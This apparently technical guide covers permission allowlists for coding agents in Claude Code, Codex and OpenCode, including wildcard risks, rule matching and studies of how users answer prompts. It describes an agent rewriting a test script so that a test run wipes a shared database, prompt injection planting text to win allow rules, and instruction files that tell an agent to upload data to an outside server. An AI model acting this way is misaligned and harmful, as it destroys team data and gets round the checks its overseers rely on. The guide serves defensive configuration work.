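`npx` and `python` would stay out of the allowlist no matter how often they had been approved. Each of the 14 `npx` approvals was for a particular tool, such as a type checker, but `Bash(npx *)` would approve every package with any arguments. Because `npx` downloads a package from a public registry if the project doesn't already have it, the rule would cover code that nobody on the project has seen. The 12 `python` approvals were also for particular programs, but `Bash(python *)` would cover any program the agent writes later.

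The people who maintain lists of risky rules mostly agree that it is risky to allow an interpreter with a wildcard. Apache Magpie's audit flags `Bash(python3 *)`, `Bash(bash *)` and `Bash(uv run *)`, among others, as equivalent to allowing arbitrary code. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside certain broad rules, including those with a wildcard after an interpreter such as `python`, `node` or `ruby`. Anthropic explains that the classifier would otherwise never see the commands most capable of causing damage. It adds that its list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete", so a developer can't assume that a rule is harmless just because Claude Code has kept it.

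A specific command within these groups may still be worth allowing. If most of the 14 `npx` prompts were for the same type check, the developer could allow only that command with `Bash(npx tsc --noEmit)`. This rule works best when the project already has TypeScript installed, so that `npx` has nothing to download. An exact rule for `python`, such as `Bash(python scripts/report.py)`, is weaker because the agent may be able to edit the script.

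`npm test` has this weakness as well, although it looks like an ordinary command. npm looks up the script in the project's `package.json`, which might contain these lines:

```json
{
  "scripts": {
    "test": "vitest run",
    "lint": "eslint src"
  }
}
```

Here `npm test` starts Vitest, a program that runs tests. Suppose the tests fail because old records have built up in the database. To fix this, the agent changes the line to `"test": "node scripts/reset-db.js && vitest run"`. Now `npm test` empties the database before it runs the tests. If the developer's settings point at a database that the whole team uses, the next test run deletes everyone's records.

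`Bash(npm test *)` still approves that run because the text of the command hasn't changed. Claude Code splits compound commands that appear in a tool call, but it doesn't split this one because it is in the package file. If the file defines `pretest` and `posttest` scripts, npm also runs them before and after the tests, so a reviewer who reads only the `test` line can miss part of what happens.

In Manual mode, the developer would see a prompt for the edit to `package.json`. In acceptEdits mode, which automatically accepts file edits inside the project, the developer would see no prompt for the edit or the test run. An ask rule for `Edit(package.json)` restores the prompt for the edit. The rule covers Claude Code's own editing tools and the shell's common file commands, but not a program that opens the file and writes to it.

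The ask rule also doesn't cover the tests. A coding agent often writes new tests, so allowing `npm test` lets it run code it has just written, even if the package file never changes.

Sources disagree on whether to allow `npm run`. *claude code permissions*, a developer's annotated set of rules, allows `npm run` and `npm test` because they run only what the project's files already define, and the developer "has already approved what those scripts do". The same set puts `npx` under its ask rules. Apache Magpie includes `Bash(npm run *)` in its list of forbidden wildcards, next to the rules for interpreters.

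The first argument holds for scripts that the developer has read and that nobody has changed since. It fails once the agent can edit the file, and Magpie's stricter view of what the rule permits is then more accurate. The wildcard also covers scripts for other purposes, such as deploying the website. Allowing `test` and `lint` by name instead means the agent still needs approval to run the deploy script, which helps if it tries to do so by mistake, but doesn't protect against changes to the contents of `test`.

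There is still good reason to allow `npm test`, because removing its prompt gives up very little protection. The prompt shows the command but not the script, so a developer who answers it for the sixty-fifth time learns nothing about what will run. Protection has to come from reviewing edits to the package file and from a sandbox, which limits what the tests can reach no matter who wrote them.

### How wide to make each pattern

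After deciding to allow a group, the developer has to write a pattern for it. The log contains past commands, and the pattern has to fit future ones. For the four groups in the example, the patterns could go wrong in either direction:

| Group | Too wide | Reasonable | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | `Bash(npm *)` also publishes packages | `Bash(npm test *)` | `Bash(npm test)` misses `npm test -- login` |
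| `npm run lint` | `Bash(npm run *)` also runs a deployment script | `Bash(npm run lint *)` | `Bash(npm run lint)` misses a check of one folder |
| `gh pr view` | `Bash(gh pr *)` also merges changes | `Bash(gh pr view *)` | `Bash(gh pr view 412)` covers one proposed change |
| `git commit` | `Bash(git *)` also uploads | `Bash(git commit *)` | `Bash(git commit -m "Fix login")` covers one message |

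Copying a command out of the log produces the narrow patterns in the right-hand column. They are harmless but nearly useless, and a settings file can fill up with hundreds of them. People often write the wide patterns because they have grown impatient with the narrow ones.

The developer replays the log by matching each of the 200 recorded lines against the proposed rules and counting the lines that would still prompt. This exposes rules that are too narrow. For example, if three of the 28 `gh pr view` prompts concerned change number 412, a rule for that number would leave the other 25 prompts, so the developer can see that it needs a wildcard.

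Wide patterns pass the same test easily. `Bash(gh pr *)` removes 28 prompts, the same number as `Bash(gh pr view *)`, because the agent never tried to merge anything during the logged period. `Bash(npm *)` removes 94, as many as the two separate npm rules. `Bash(*)`, which allows every shell command, removes all 200. A developer who chose patterns by their replay results would tend to choose the widest.

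Replaying the log shows that a pattern is too broad only if the log contains a command that should still require approval. `Bash(git *)` removes 30 prompts instead of the expected 22, and the extra eight are the uploads. If the agent had uploaded nothing in those weeks, the two git patterns would also have removed the same number of prompts.

The developer therefore needs a second list, of commands that must still trigger a prompt under the new rules. For this project it might include `npm publish`, `npm run deploy`, `gh pr merge 412` and `git push origin main`. It should also include any command the user has refused in the past. If a proposed rule matches anything on the list, its pattern is too wide. The list only covers dangers its author thought of, so finding no matches is weaker evidence about wide patterns than the replay is about narrow ones.

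The accuracy of both checks depends on how closely they reproduce Claude Code's matching. A script that compares plain text will make mistakes with wrappers, variables and compound commands. Before relying on its totals, the developer can try a few of the proposed rules in a real session and see whether the prompts disappear.

### Why a person has to read the proposal

A transcript includes the agent's commands and whatever it read during the session, such as source files, error messages, web pages and comments from strangers. A model that builds an allowlist from transcripts may therefore take in text written by an outsider. An attacker could plant a sentence claiming that a certain command is read-only or that the team has already approved it. If the model added a rule based on that claim, the rule would also apply in later sessions.

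The logged commands may also be unsafe. If an injection misled the agent in several sessions, the log contains the resulting commands, and their frequency makes them more likely to be added to the allowlist. Three occurrences are enough to reach the threshold Masaoka describes for the built-in skill.

The *Claude Permissions Optimizer* uses a script to extract the commands and sort them by fixed criteria. This gives planted text less chance to influence the result, but the commands still come from the log. As a further precaution, Axiomantic's skill only proposes rules and never writes to the settings file. Its proposal has separate lists for commands that change things and commands it couldn't classify, and the user copies the rules into the settings file.

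The built-in skill writes to the settings file that a project usually shares through git. The developer should review the change before committing it, since the rules may then also apply on colleagues' machines. Masaoka's run also shows that a rule can come from a different project, because the skill counts across all projects.

For each proposed rule, the reviewer should think of the most harmful command that the pattern would match and decide whether it may run unattended. If the rule allows a script to run, the reviewer should open the file that defines the script and check who can change it. The reviewer should also look for text that doesn't belong in a shared file, such as a password or an internal server's address, which a long pattern can carry over from the original command.

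## What past approvals can and cannot justify

In the invented log of 200 prompts, the developer approved `npm test` 64 times, so an allow rule would have saved 64 interruptions. Research on how people answer permission prompts casts doubt on treating those approvals as 64 judgements that the command is safe, and simple statistics limit what a developer can conclude by treating them as 64 trials that ended well.

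### What a 93% approval rate measures

Anthropic mentions in passing that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but doesn't give the number of users, the period or the kinds of command. In August 2026, it put the rate at 97%. Without details of either sample, the difference doesn't establish a trend.

The rate covers only calls that reached the user. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, so the rate includes few answers from the users least willing to answer prompts.

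Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose that 3 of every 100 prompted calls deserve a refusal. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those three approves 97%. A developer who reads nothing and refuses three at random, perhaps to stop the agent and change the request, also approves 97% but blocks only about 3% of the bad calls. The approval rate depends on how many calls are bad and how well the user spots them, so the rate alone can't determine both.

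Separating them requires calls that are known to be bad, and Anthropic planted such calls in an experiment with paid testers. Over all sessions, 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Refusing at random at the usual rate would have caught about 3%, so some testers were evidently reading the commands. But six out of seven approved the dangerous one, and the 5% caught late in a session is not far above chance. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from ordinary users, not testers.

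Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. That may be true, but a user can reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure attention to danger either.

A user may have approved a logged command without knowing what it would do, because even a careful reader can judge only what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

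### How approval changes with experience

New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong, whereas beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also cites this pattern as evidence that approval habits change with experience.

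If that explanation is right, an experienced user's approval may mean "go ahead, I'm watching". An allow rule keeps the approval but can't ensure that anyone is still watching. The figures may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who dislike working this way probably stop before their 750th session.

Code review shows a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that as reviewers gain experience, they approve a larger share of agent-written changes and request fewer corrections. Their median response time also rises, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the paper suggests may be due to a growing backlog. Here too, a rising approval rate has several possible causes, including better code.

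Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

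Users may give the least thought to "always allow", the answer that should carry the most weight in an approval history. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use this option simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers show that users can grant a lasting permission just to end an interruption.

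The resulting rules can be far broader than the commands that prompted them. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active terminal users had manually created a shell allow rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have wildcard rules for interpreters such as `python`, which permit nearly as much. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who has manually created a shell rule has one that lets arbitrary code run.

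Considered answers are also hard to reuse because they depend on circumstances that the command doesn't show. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 67.3% said they were less likely to do so when the action didn't fit the task. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Approving `rm -r build` in a disposable container is a sensible decision about that container, but the log may contain only the command.

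Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also want users to be able to say whether a refusal applies to one action or to the whole approach. Otherwise, a refusal is ambiguous too. A developer may refuse `git push` because the tests are failing, then want to run the same command ten minutes later.

### Predicting the next answer

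A program might still predict a user's answer, even if it can't identify the reason for it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, covering areas such as travel, health and finance, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". Five of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need.

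The prediction model combines two methods. A language model receives the person's earlier decisions as examples, along with facts such as age, education and attitude to privacy. A second program uses collaborative filtering to find people who answered similarly and suggest what this person would choose. The researchers passed only the high-confidence suggestions to the language model, because adding the low-confidence ones made its predictions worse.

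The model correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, all in scenarios excluded from its training data. It was right 66.9% of the time with no earlier decisions from the user, and 77.7% with decisions from one to four scenarios. Because 5,244 of the decisions were permissions, a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. A user's history clearly helps, and without it the model is no more accurate than that program.

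Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, although a wrong refusal usually means the user has to answer a question, while a wrong permission gives data away. The model predicted "share" for 15.2% of the decisions where the person had said "never" (about 350 of 2,319). When Wu and colleagues accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would still have to decide the rest.

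Some users were much harder to predict than others. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. For one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, accuracy was 49%.

The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time", because the researchers counted only "always" and "never" as settled preferences. The accuracy figures therefore exclude cases in which people wanted to keep deciding for themselves. Accuracy here means agreement with the person's choice, which could be poor. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

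Wu and colleagues limit their work to data and say that an agent's actions in the world need separate treatment. There are good reasons not to apply their results to shell commands. A person is the authority on whether to share their birthday, which is largely a matter of preference, but they can be wrong about whether a command will empty the team's database. Collaborative filtering has a further problem, because another developer who approved `npm test` was approving a different script in a different project. Shell commands also vary much more than requests for one type of data, since a single option can turn a preview into a deletion.

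The survey by Michael and Roesner sets this approach beside the alternatives. Besides sorting 21 systems by enforcement, it sorts them by how they derive a policy from what the user does or says:

| How the system derives its policy | Systems | A comparable way to get an allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts it from the request, the context or earlier decisions | 7 | A model reads past sessions and chooses the rules |
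| A model translates the user's explicit instructions | 4 | The user describes the rule and a model writes it |
| Ordinary code translates the user's choice | 2 | A script turns a selected option into a rule |
| The system uses exactly what the user specified | 9 | The user writes the rule by hand |
| The system derives no internal policy | 1 | None |

The counts add up to 23 because one system, AC4A, belongs in three rows. Wu and colleagues' model, in the first row, works from a limited set of past decisions, while most others in that row predict a policy from the current request or context.

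How a system derives a policy is independent of how it enforces one, so the harness will apply a badly predicted allow rule as consistently as a good one. Michael and Roesner criticise two systems that update their policies from the user's answers and offer no way to prevent or reverse the change. The design of such systems assumes that one decision extends to all future circumstances. Claude Code's saved rules rest on a similar assumption, although the user can read and delete the rules.

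When users write their own rules, nobody has to guess what they meant, but they have to anticipate what will come up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and that the rules they had written blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, which returned those decisions to the approval prompt, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

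### What a run of harmless calls shows

The approval history might still be useful as a record of outcomes. If the agent ran a command 20 times and nothing went wrong, that is some evidence that the command is safe, whatever the user was thinking when they approved it.

Let *p* be the chance that any one call does harm. If the calls are independent, the chance that *n* calls in a row do no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

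*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the chance that a call does harm. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact bound is about 14% after 20 harmless calls and 1.5% after 200. For the 64 approved runs of `npm test`, it would be 4.6%, assuming that none did harm.

One harmful test run in seven is only an upper bound, and the true rate is probably far lower. But the developer is confident of that because they know what a test script normally does, and the 20 calls add very little to that confidence. If the command were unfamiliar, the same 20 calls would be nearly all the evidence the developer had.

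The calculation also assumes that future calls resemble past ones. That assumption can fail in several ordinary ways:

- The pattern covers more than the log does. Eight harmless uploads to a developer's own branch reveal nothing about an upload to the main branch, though `Bash(git push *)` allows both.
- The code behind the command changes, as when someone edits the test script in `package.json`.
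- The work changes. An agent that has spent a month on page layouts starts on a database migration.
- An outsider influences the command. After a prompt injection, the next call may be one that someone chose because it does harm, so the earlier rate no longer applies.

Repetition can also make the record look like stronger evidence than it is. Sixty-four runs of the same tests in one afternoon use the same script, database and settings, so they provide much less evidence than 64 runs in varied conditions.

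Two further biases make the record look too good. First, it contains the outcomes of approved calls only, so it omits any dangerous calls that the user refused, which an allow rule would also let run. Second, some harm goes unnoticed. For example, a command that sent a password to an outside server would appear in the log as a successful call.

### When dropping a prompt pays

A small risk can still be worth taking if the prompt costs more than it saves. Let *c* be the time needed to answer the prompt, *d* the chance that the user would catch a harmful call, and *L* the loss if the call goes through. Without the prompt, the expected loss per call is *p* × *L*. With it, the user spends *c* and still misses some harmful calls, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Dropping the prompt therefore pays when

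*c* > *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose an answer takes five seconds, the user would catch half of the harmful calls, and the worst likely result is the loss of 40 working hours, or 144,000 seconds. Then *p* has to be below 5 / (0.5 × 144,000), which is 1 in 14,400. By the rule of three, establishing that from history alone would take about 43,000 harmless calls, or more than eight years at 20 calls every working day.

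Catching half is generous, given that testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 5% late in a session. The table gives the results for both values, with the same five seconds per answer:

| Loss from one harmful call | Harm rate below which dropping pays, *d* = 0.5 | Harmless calls needed | Harm rate below which dropping pays, *d* = 0.05 | Harmless calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 60 | 180 | 1 in 6 | 18 |
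| 1 hour | 1 in 360 | 1,080 | 1 in 36 | 108 |
| 8 hours | 1 in 2,880 | 8,640 | 1 in 288 | 864 |
| 40 hours | 1 in 14,400 | 43,200 | 1 in 1,440 | 4,320 |

Inattentive users need less evidence before they drop a prompt, because a prompt that catches one harmful call in twenty is worth little. If one call in 1,440 is harmful and the possible loss is 40 hours, each call carries an expected loss of 100 seconds, and the inattentive user's prompt removes only five of those seconds. Reducing the other 95 requires a control that doesn't depend on the user's attention, such as a sandbox or a decision not to let the agent run the command.

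The five-second figure also leaves out approval fatigue, which lowers *d* for the prompts that follow a routine one. This strengthens the case for allowing harmless commands, but it doesn't help identify which commands are harmless.

The formula explains why the developer in the example could allow `npm test` with only 64 runs on record. The prompt doesn't show the script, so *d* is close to zero and the prompt prevents almost no loss. The 64 harmless runs are weak statistical evidence. If *d* were 0.5, they would justify dropping the prompt only if the loss from a bad run is under about four minutes.

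The result for `git push` is different because the prompt may show where the upload is going, so an attentive user has a fair chance of catching a mistake, and an upload to the wrong place can be harmful. A rule would also save little time. Eight prompts at five seconds each took 40 seconds over the whole logged period, compared with more than five minutes for the 64 test prompts.

The approval history is therefore a good source for one side of the comparison, the time a rule would save, because it records the number of prompts. It provides very little evidence about *p* for rare harm and none about a loss that hasn't happened yet. The developer has to judge those from what the command can do.

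### Commands an agent used and commands it needed

System administrators faced a version of this problem long before coding agents. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, refuses operations that its policy doesn't permit and logs them. The tool audit2allow reads that log and writes rules that would have allowed the operations. Its manual tells administrators to take care that the operations they permit don't pose a security threat. This caution matters because no person has approved the logged operations. If SELinux stops an intruder's program from reading a password file, audit2allow can write a rule that allows the program to read it.

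IAM Access Analyzer, a tool for Amazon's cloud, can generate a policy from what a user or service did over up to 90 days. It starts from activity that succeeded, so it usually helps to narrow permissions that were too broad. Amazon advises customers to review and adapt the result. Its documentation lists actions that the underlying log doesn't record, such as handing a role to another service, so the generated policy leaves out the permissions for them. The policy can also omit permissions needed only by a job that runs once a year.

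Both tools derive permissions from past use, as does an allowlist built from approvals, but what was used can differ from what is needed. The yearly job needs a permission that never appears in the log, and an agent may often run a command that its task didn't require.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether an agent needs a permission by removing it and checking whether the agent can still finish the task. The paper applies this test to the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents, since an attacker can add a request to such a file. In its running example, the agent is asked to rename one function, but the project's instruction file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server.

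Aletheia first has a language model translate the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. The system then runs the task in a sandbox with all three permissions granted, and three more times, each time withholding a different one. Every run starts from the same copy of the project and includes the original instructions, so the agent still sees the request to upload. Functional tests then check whether the agent renamed the function correctly. If the work passes both with and without a permission, Aletheia marks that permission as unnecessary for the task and the file as suspicious.

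Removing a permission doesn't always reduce access. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its separate permission for one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run afterwards doesn't show whether the agent needs the file. Aletheia therefore compares what the sandbox allows before and after the removal, and uses the result only when the second sandbox allows strictly less.

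Shi and colleagues tested the system on 314 files with planted attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged every attack and three of the harmless files (3.5%). Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds on average and cost about $0.22. If future attacks resemble these, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three.

That condition is hard to meet here because the study covered only one model and one task. Renaming a function requires very little access, so almost any request for credentials or an outside connection is unnecessary. Publishing a package would require some of the same permissions, and it would be harder to tell a legitimate upload from a planted one.

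A successful run without a permission shows that the agent could complete the task without it, but a failed run doesn't show that the permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a poor plan or run out of time. Even if the agent succeeds when each permission is removed separately, a developer can't safely assume that it will succeed when all of them are removed together. If either of two editing tools can do the job, for example, the agent still needs one of them.

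A developer can try a small version of this test on an allowlist by choosing a task with reliable tests, restoring the project to its starting point, and rerunning the task with one allow rule replaced by a deny rule. If the agent finishes without `docker compose`, for example, that task didn't need it, however often the command appears in the log. The result is weaker than Aletheia's, because the agent may have reached the same containers through a command that the deny rule doesn't match. The developer should read the transcript of the second run before deleting the allow rule.

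## Rule matching in Codex and OpenCode

Like Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode let a developer allow a command, require a prompt before it runs, or refuse it. But they apply rules differently, so Claude Code's rules don't carry over unchanged. Codex compares a command with a rule as lists of words, while Claude Code compares them as text. In OpenCode, a later rule overrides an earlier one, even if the earlier one is stricter.

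### How Codex matches a command

Codex rules are short pieces of code in files that end in `.rules`. Their language, Starlark, looks like Python but can't change files or cause other side effects. OpenAI's *Rules*, as of 3 June 2026, calls the feature experimental, so developers should check the details against their installed version. This rule forces a prompt before any upload:

```python
prefix_rule(
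    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
)
```

Codex treats `git push origin main` as a list of four arguments and compares them with the pattern's elements from left to right. The rule matches if every element of the pattern matches, regardless of any arguments that follow. The pattern `["git", "push"]` therefore serves the same purpose as `Bash(git push *)` in Claude Code.

An element can also be a list of alternatives. OpenAI's (2026) account of how it configures Codex for its own staff includes an allow rule with the pattern `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`, which covers two subcommands that display proposed changes on GitHub. A similar rule allows `kubectl` with `get`, `describe` or `logs`, for inspecting the company's running services. These commands are read-only, but `kubectl get` can display stored passwords, so a team that copies the rule should first check what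 its developers' accounts can access.

A rule's decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, as Claude Code does. If a rule omits the decision, Codex uses `allow`, so an unfinished rule for `git push` permits pushes. A rule can include a justification, which Codex may show when it prompts or refuses. OpenAI recommends using it to name an alternative to a forbidden command.

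An allow rule in Codex lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks for approval to edit files outside the workspace or to run commands that need the network. Much ordinary work therefore needs no allow rule, because it can run inside the sandbox without a prompt.

In Codex, an allow rule for `npm test` would let the tests, and anything they run, execute outside the sandbox. If the tests work offline, the developer can omit the rule and keep them sandboxed without getting prompts. Both of OpenAI's own allow rules cover commands that normally contact a server, which gives those commands a reason to run outside the sandbox.

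#### Shell scripts

Agents often pass a whole line of text to a shell. Codex then receives a list such as `["bash", "-lc", "npm test && git push"]`. A rule for `git push` wouldn't match this list directly because its first argument is `bash`. If the text contains only plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex splits it into separate commands, checks each one against the rules, and applies the strictest decision to the whole line.

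Codex doesn't split shell commands that contain features such as redirections, variables, wildcards or loops. Instead, it compares its rules with the complete `bash` call. `NODE_ENV=test npm test` sets a variable, so it doesn't match a Codex allow rule for `npm test`, although it matches the equivalent rule in Claude Code.

OpenAI describes this behaviour as conservative, which is true for allow rules because the command gets no permission to leave the sandbox. But a forbidden rule for a command inside the unsplit text doesn't match either, so the outcome depends on the sandbox and the approval settings. An allow rule for `["bash", "-lc"]` is also a bad idea, since it would let every unsplit script out of the sandbox.

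### Tests written into a rule

A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it must match and commands that it must not. Codex checks them when it loads the file. OpenAI gives an example much like this one:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

The examples look redundant next to such a simple pattern, but small changes in punctuation alter what a pattern means. Each of these could pass for a rule about `git push`:

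| Pattern | What it matches | Example that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `["git push"]` | A program whose name is `git push`, with the space | `git push origin main` should match but doesn't |
| `["git", "push", "*"]` | A push whose next argument is an actual asterisk | `git push origin main` should match but doesn't |
| `[["git", "push"]]` | Any command that starts with `git` or with `push` | `git status` shouldn't match but does |

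Readers who know what a pattern is meant to match tend to read that meaning into it. Someone used to Claude Code could easily add the asterisk by mistake, and in a forbidden rule it would leave ordinary pushes unblocked. The third pattern passes the `match` example, so only the `not_match` example reveals the error. OpenAI's sample rule for `gh pr view` includes a `not_match` example to show a different limit, which is that the rule doesn't match when an option comes between `pr` and `view`, because a prefix can't skip a word.

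A developer can also test any command from the terminal:

```shell
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  -- git push origin main
```

The output lists the matching rules and the strictest decision among them. In OpenAI's sample for a command that matches no rules, the list is empty and there is no decision, which means the rules neither approve nor refuse the command.

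These tests use the command the author typed, which may differ from the one Codex receives. *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows* (xoofee, 2026) describes an allow rule for `git` followed by `add`, `commit`, `status`, `diff` or `log` that had no effect on Windows, apparently because Codex ran git through PowerShell and the list of arguments began with PowerShell's path.

xoofee then put that path in the pattern, followed by `"-Command"` and `"git commit"`. This failed too, probably because PowerShell received the whole git command, including the commit message, as one argument. Replacing `"git commit"` with `["git", "commit"]` didn't help, since Codex reads an inner list as alternatives. Only a rule with the exact full command worked.

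This is one user's report from April 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. But a `match` example of `git commit` would probably have passed for the original rule, even though the rule did nothing in practice. Each important rule is therefore also worth trying in a real session, on the operating system where it will be used.

### The rule Codex saves after an approval

When the user adds a command to the allowlist from a prompt, Codex writes a rule to `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`. This file is per-user, so the rule applies to all of that user's projects. The corresponding choice in Claude Code applies to one repository.

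Codex may also propose a prefix rule when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI advises users to review the suggested prefix carefully. Suppose the user is approving `git push origin login-fix`, which uploads the `login-fix` branch. A rule for `["git", "push"]` would cover every push to every destination. A rule for all four words is much narrower, but it still permits the same push with options added at the end, because a prefix doesn't limit what follows it.

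### Why a general rule comes first in OpenCode

OpenCode 2 keeps its rules in one ordered list. According to OpenCode's *Permissions* as of 25 November 2026, each rule has an action (such as running a shell command), a resource (such as the command's text) and an effect (`allow`, `ask` or `deny`). In the resource, `*` matches any number of characters and `?` matches exactly one. The pattern must match the whole text, so `git push` matches only the command without arguments, while `git push *` matches it with or without them.

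When several rules match, the last one in the list decides. A general rule therefore has to come before its exceptions:

```json
{
  "permissions": [
    { "action": "shell", "resource": "*", "effect": "ask" },
    { "action": "shell", "resource": "npm run lint *", "effect": "allow" },
    { "action": "shell", "resource": "git push *", "effect": "deny" }
  ]
}
```

If the developer moves the general rule to the end, it becomes the last match for every shell command. OpenCode then asks for approval before running any of them, including the pushes it was supposed to refuse. If that rule's effect were `allow`, the pushes would run.

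OpenCode has published examples that order rules differently. The release notes for version 1.1.1 put the general rule, `"*": "deny"`, after a rule that allows edits to Markdown files. The version 1 documentation puts the general rule first and states that the last matching rule wins. If the last match wins, the configuration in the release notes would block every edit, including edits to Markdown files. Anyone who copied it should check the order of the rules.

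This system makes exceptions easy to write. A developer can deny `aws *` and then allow `aws s3 ls` on the next line, which Claude Code and Codex don't permit. But a later allow rule can override any deny rule. OpenCode adds the rules for an individual agent, such as a code reviewer, after the general ones, so a broad allow rule for that agent can undo a general deny rule.

For a refusal that later rules can't undo, OpenCode has a separate setting called a policy:

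```json
{
  "policies": [
    { "action": "tool.use", "resource": "shell:git push *", "effect": "deny" }
  ]
}
```

OpenCode applies policies after the rules and any saved approvals. A policy can change `allow` or `ask` to `deny`, but it never grants access.

OpenCode splits a compound command, uses the last matching rule to decide the result for each part, and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If its scanner can't safely analyse the line, OpenCode returns an error and doesn't run it, whereas Claude Code would prompt. This behaviour is recent, as OpenCode still listed the scanner that returns these errors as an experimental option on 26 October.

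OpenCode asks for permission when no rule matches, but this rarely happens because every agent starts with a base list whose first rule allows everything. The rest of that list mainly adds prompts for reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords. A developer who adds only a few deny rules therefore has a denylist, and the agent may do almost anything the list doesn't block.

Many OpenCode configurations date from version 1, which groups rules by tool. Version 2 still accepts them, according to OpenCode's *Migrate from V1*, but its own format renames the action `bash` to `shell`. Because plugins can define new actions, a version 2 rule that still uses the old name may load and match nothing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reduces this risk by warning at startup when a deny or ask rule names an unknown tool. Both versions of OpenCode may be in use for some time. OpenCode's *Changelog*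 shows 2.4.4 as the newest release on 4 December 2026, and recent copies of version 1 offer the upgrade without requiring it.

### One policy in three products

Suppose a developer wants the agent to run tests freely, ask before a push and never force one. A forced push replaces the shared copy of a branch even if that discards a colleague's work. In Claude Code, the policy could look like this:

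```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push --force*)", "Bash(git push * --force*)"]
  }
}
```

There are two deny rules because the option can come straight after `push` or later in the line. In Codex, the developer writes:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["npm", "test"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
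prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Push without --force, or ask the user to do it.",
    match = ["git push --force origin login-fix"],
    not_match = ["git push origin login-fix"],
)
```

In OpenCode, the refusals have to follow the broader rule about pushes:

```json
{
  "permissions": [
    { "action": "shell", "resource": "npm test *", "effect": "allow" },
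    { "action": "shell", "resource": "git push *", "effect": "ask" },
    { "action": "shell", "resource": "git push --force*", "effect": "deny" },
    { "action": "shell", "resource": "git push * --force*", "effect": "deny" }
  ]
}
```

The table shows the outcomes that follow from each product's documentation, with Claude Code in Manual mode and Codex in its sandbox. The last column shows what happens if the developer reverses the order of the OpenCode rules, so that the deny rules come first.

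| Command | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | OpenCode, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | Runs outside the sandbox | Runs | Runs |
| `npm run build` | Prompts | Runs in the sandbox, or prompts if it needs the network | Runs | Runs |
| `git push origin login-fix` | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| `git push --force origin login-fix` | Refused | Refused | Refused | Prompts |

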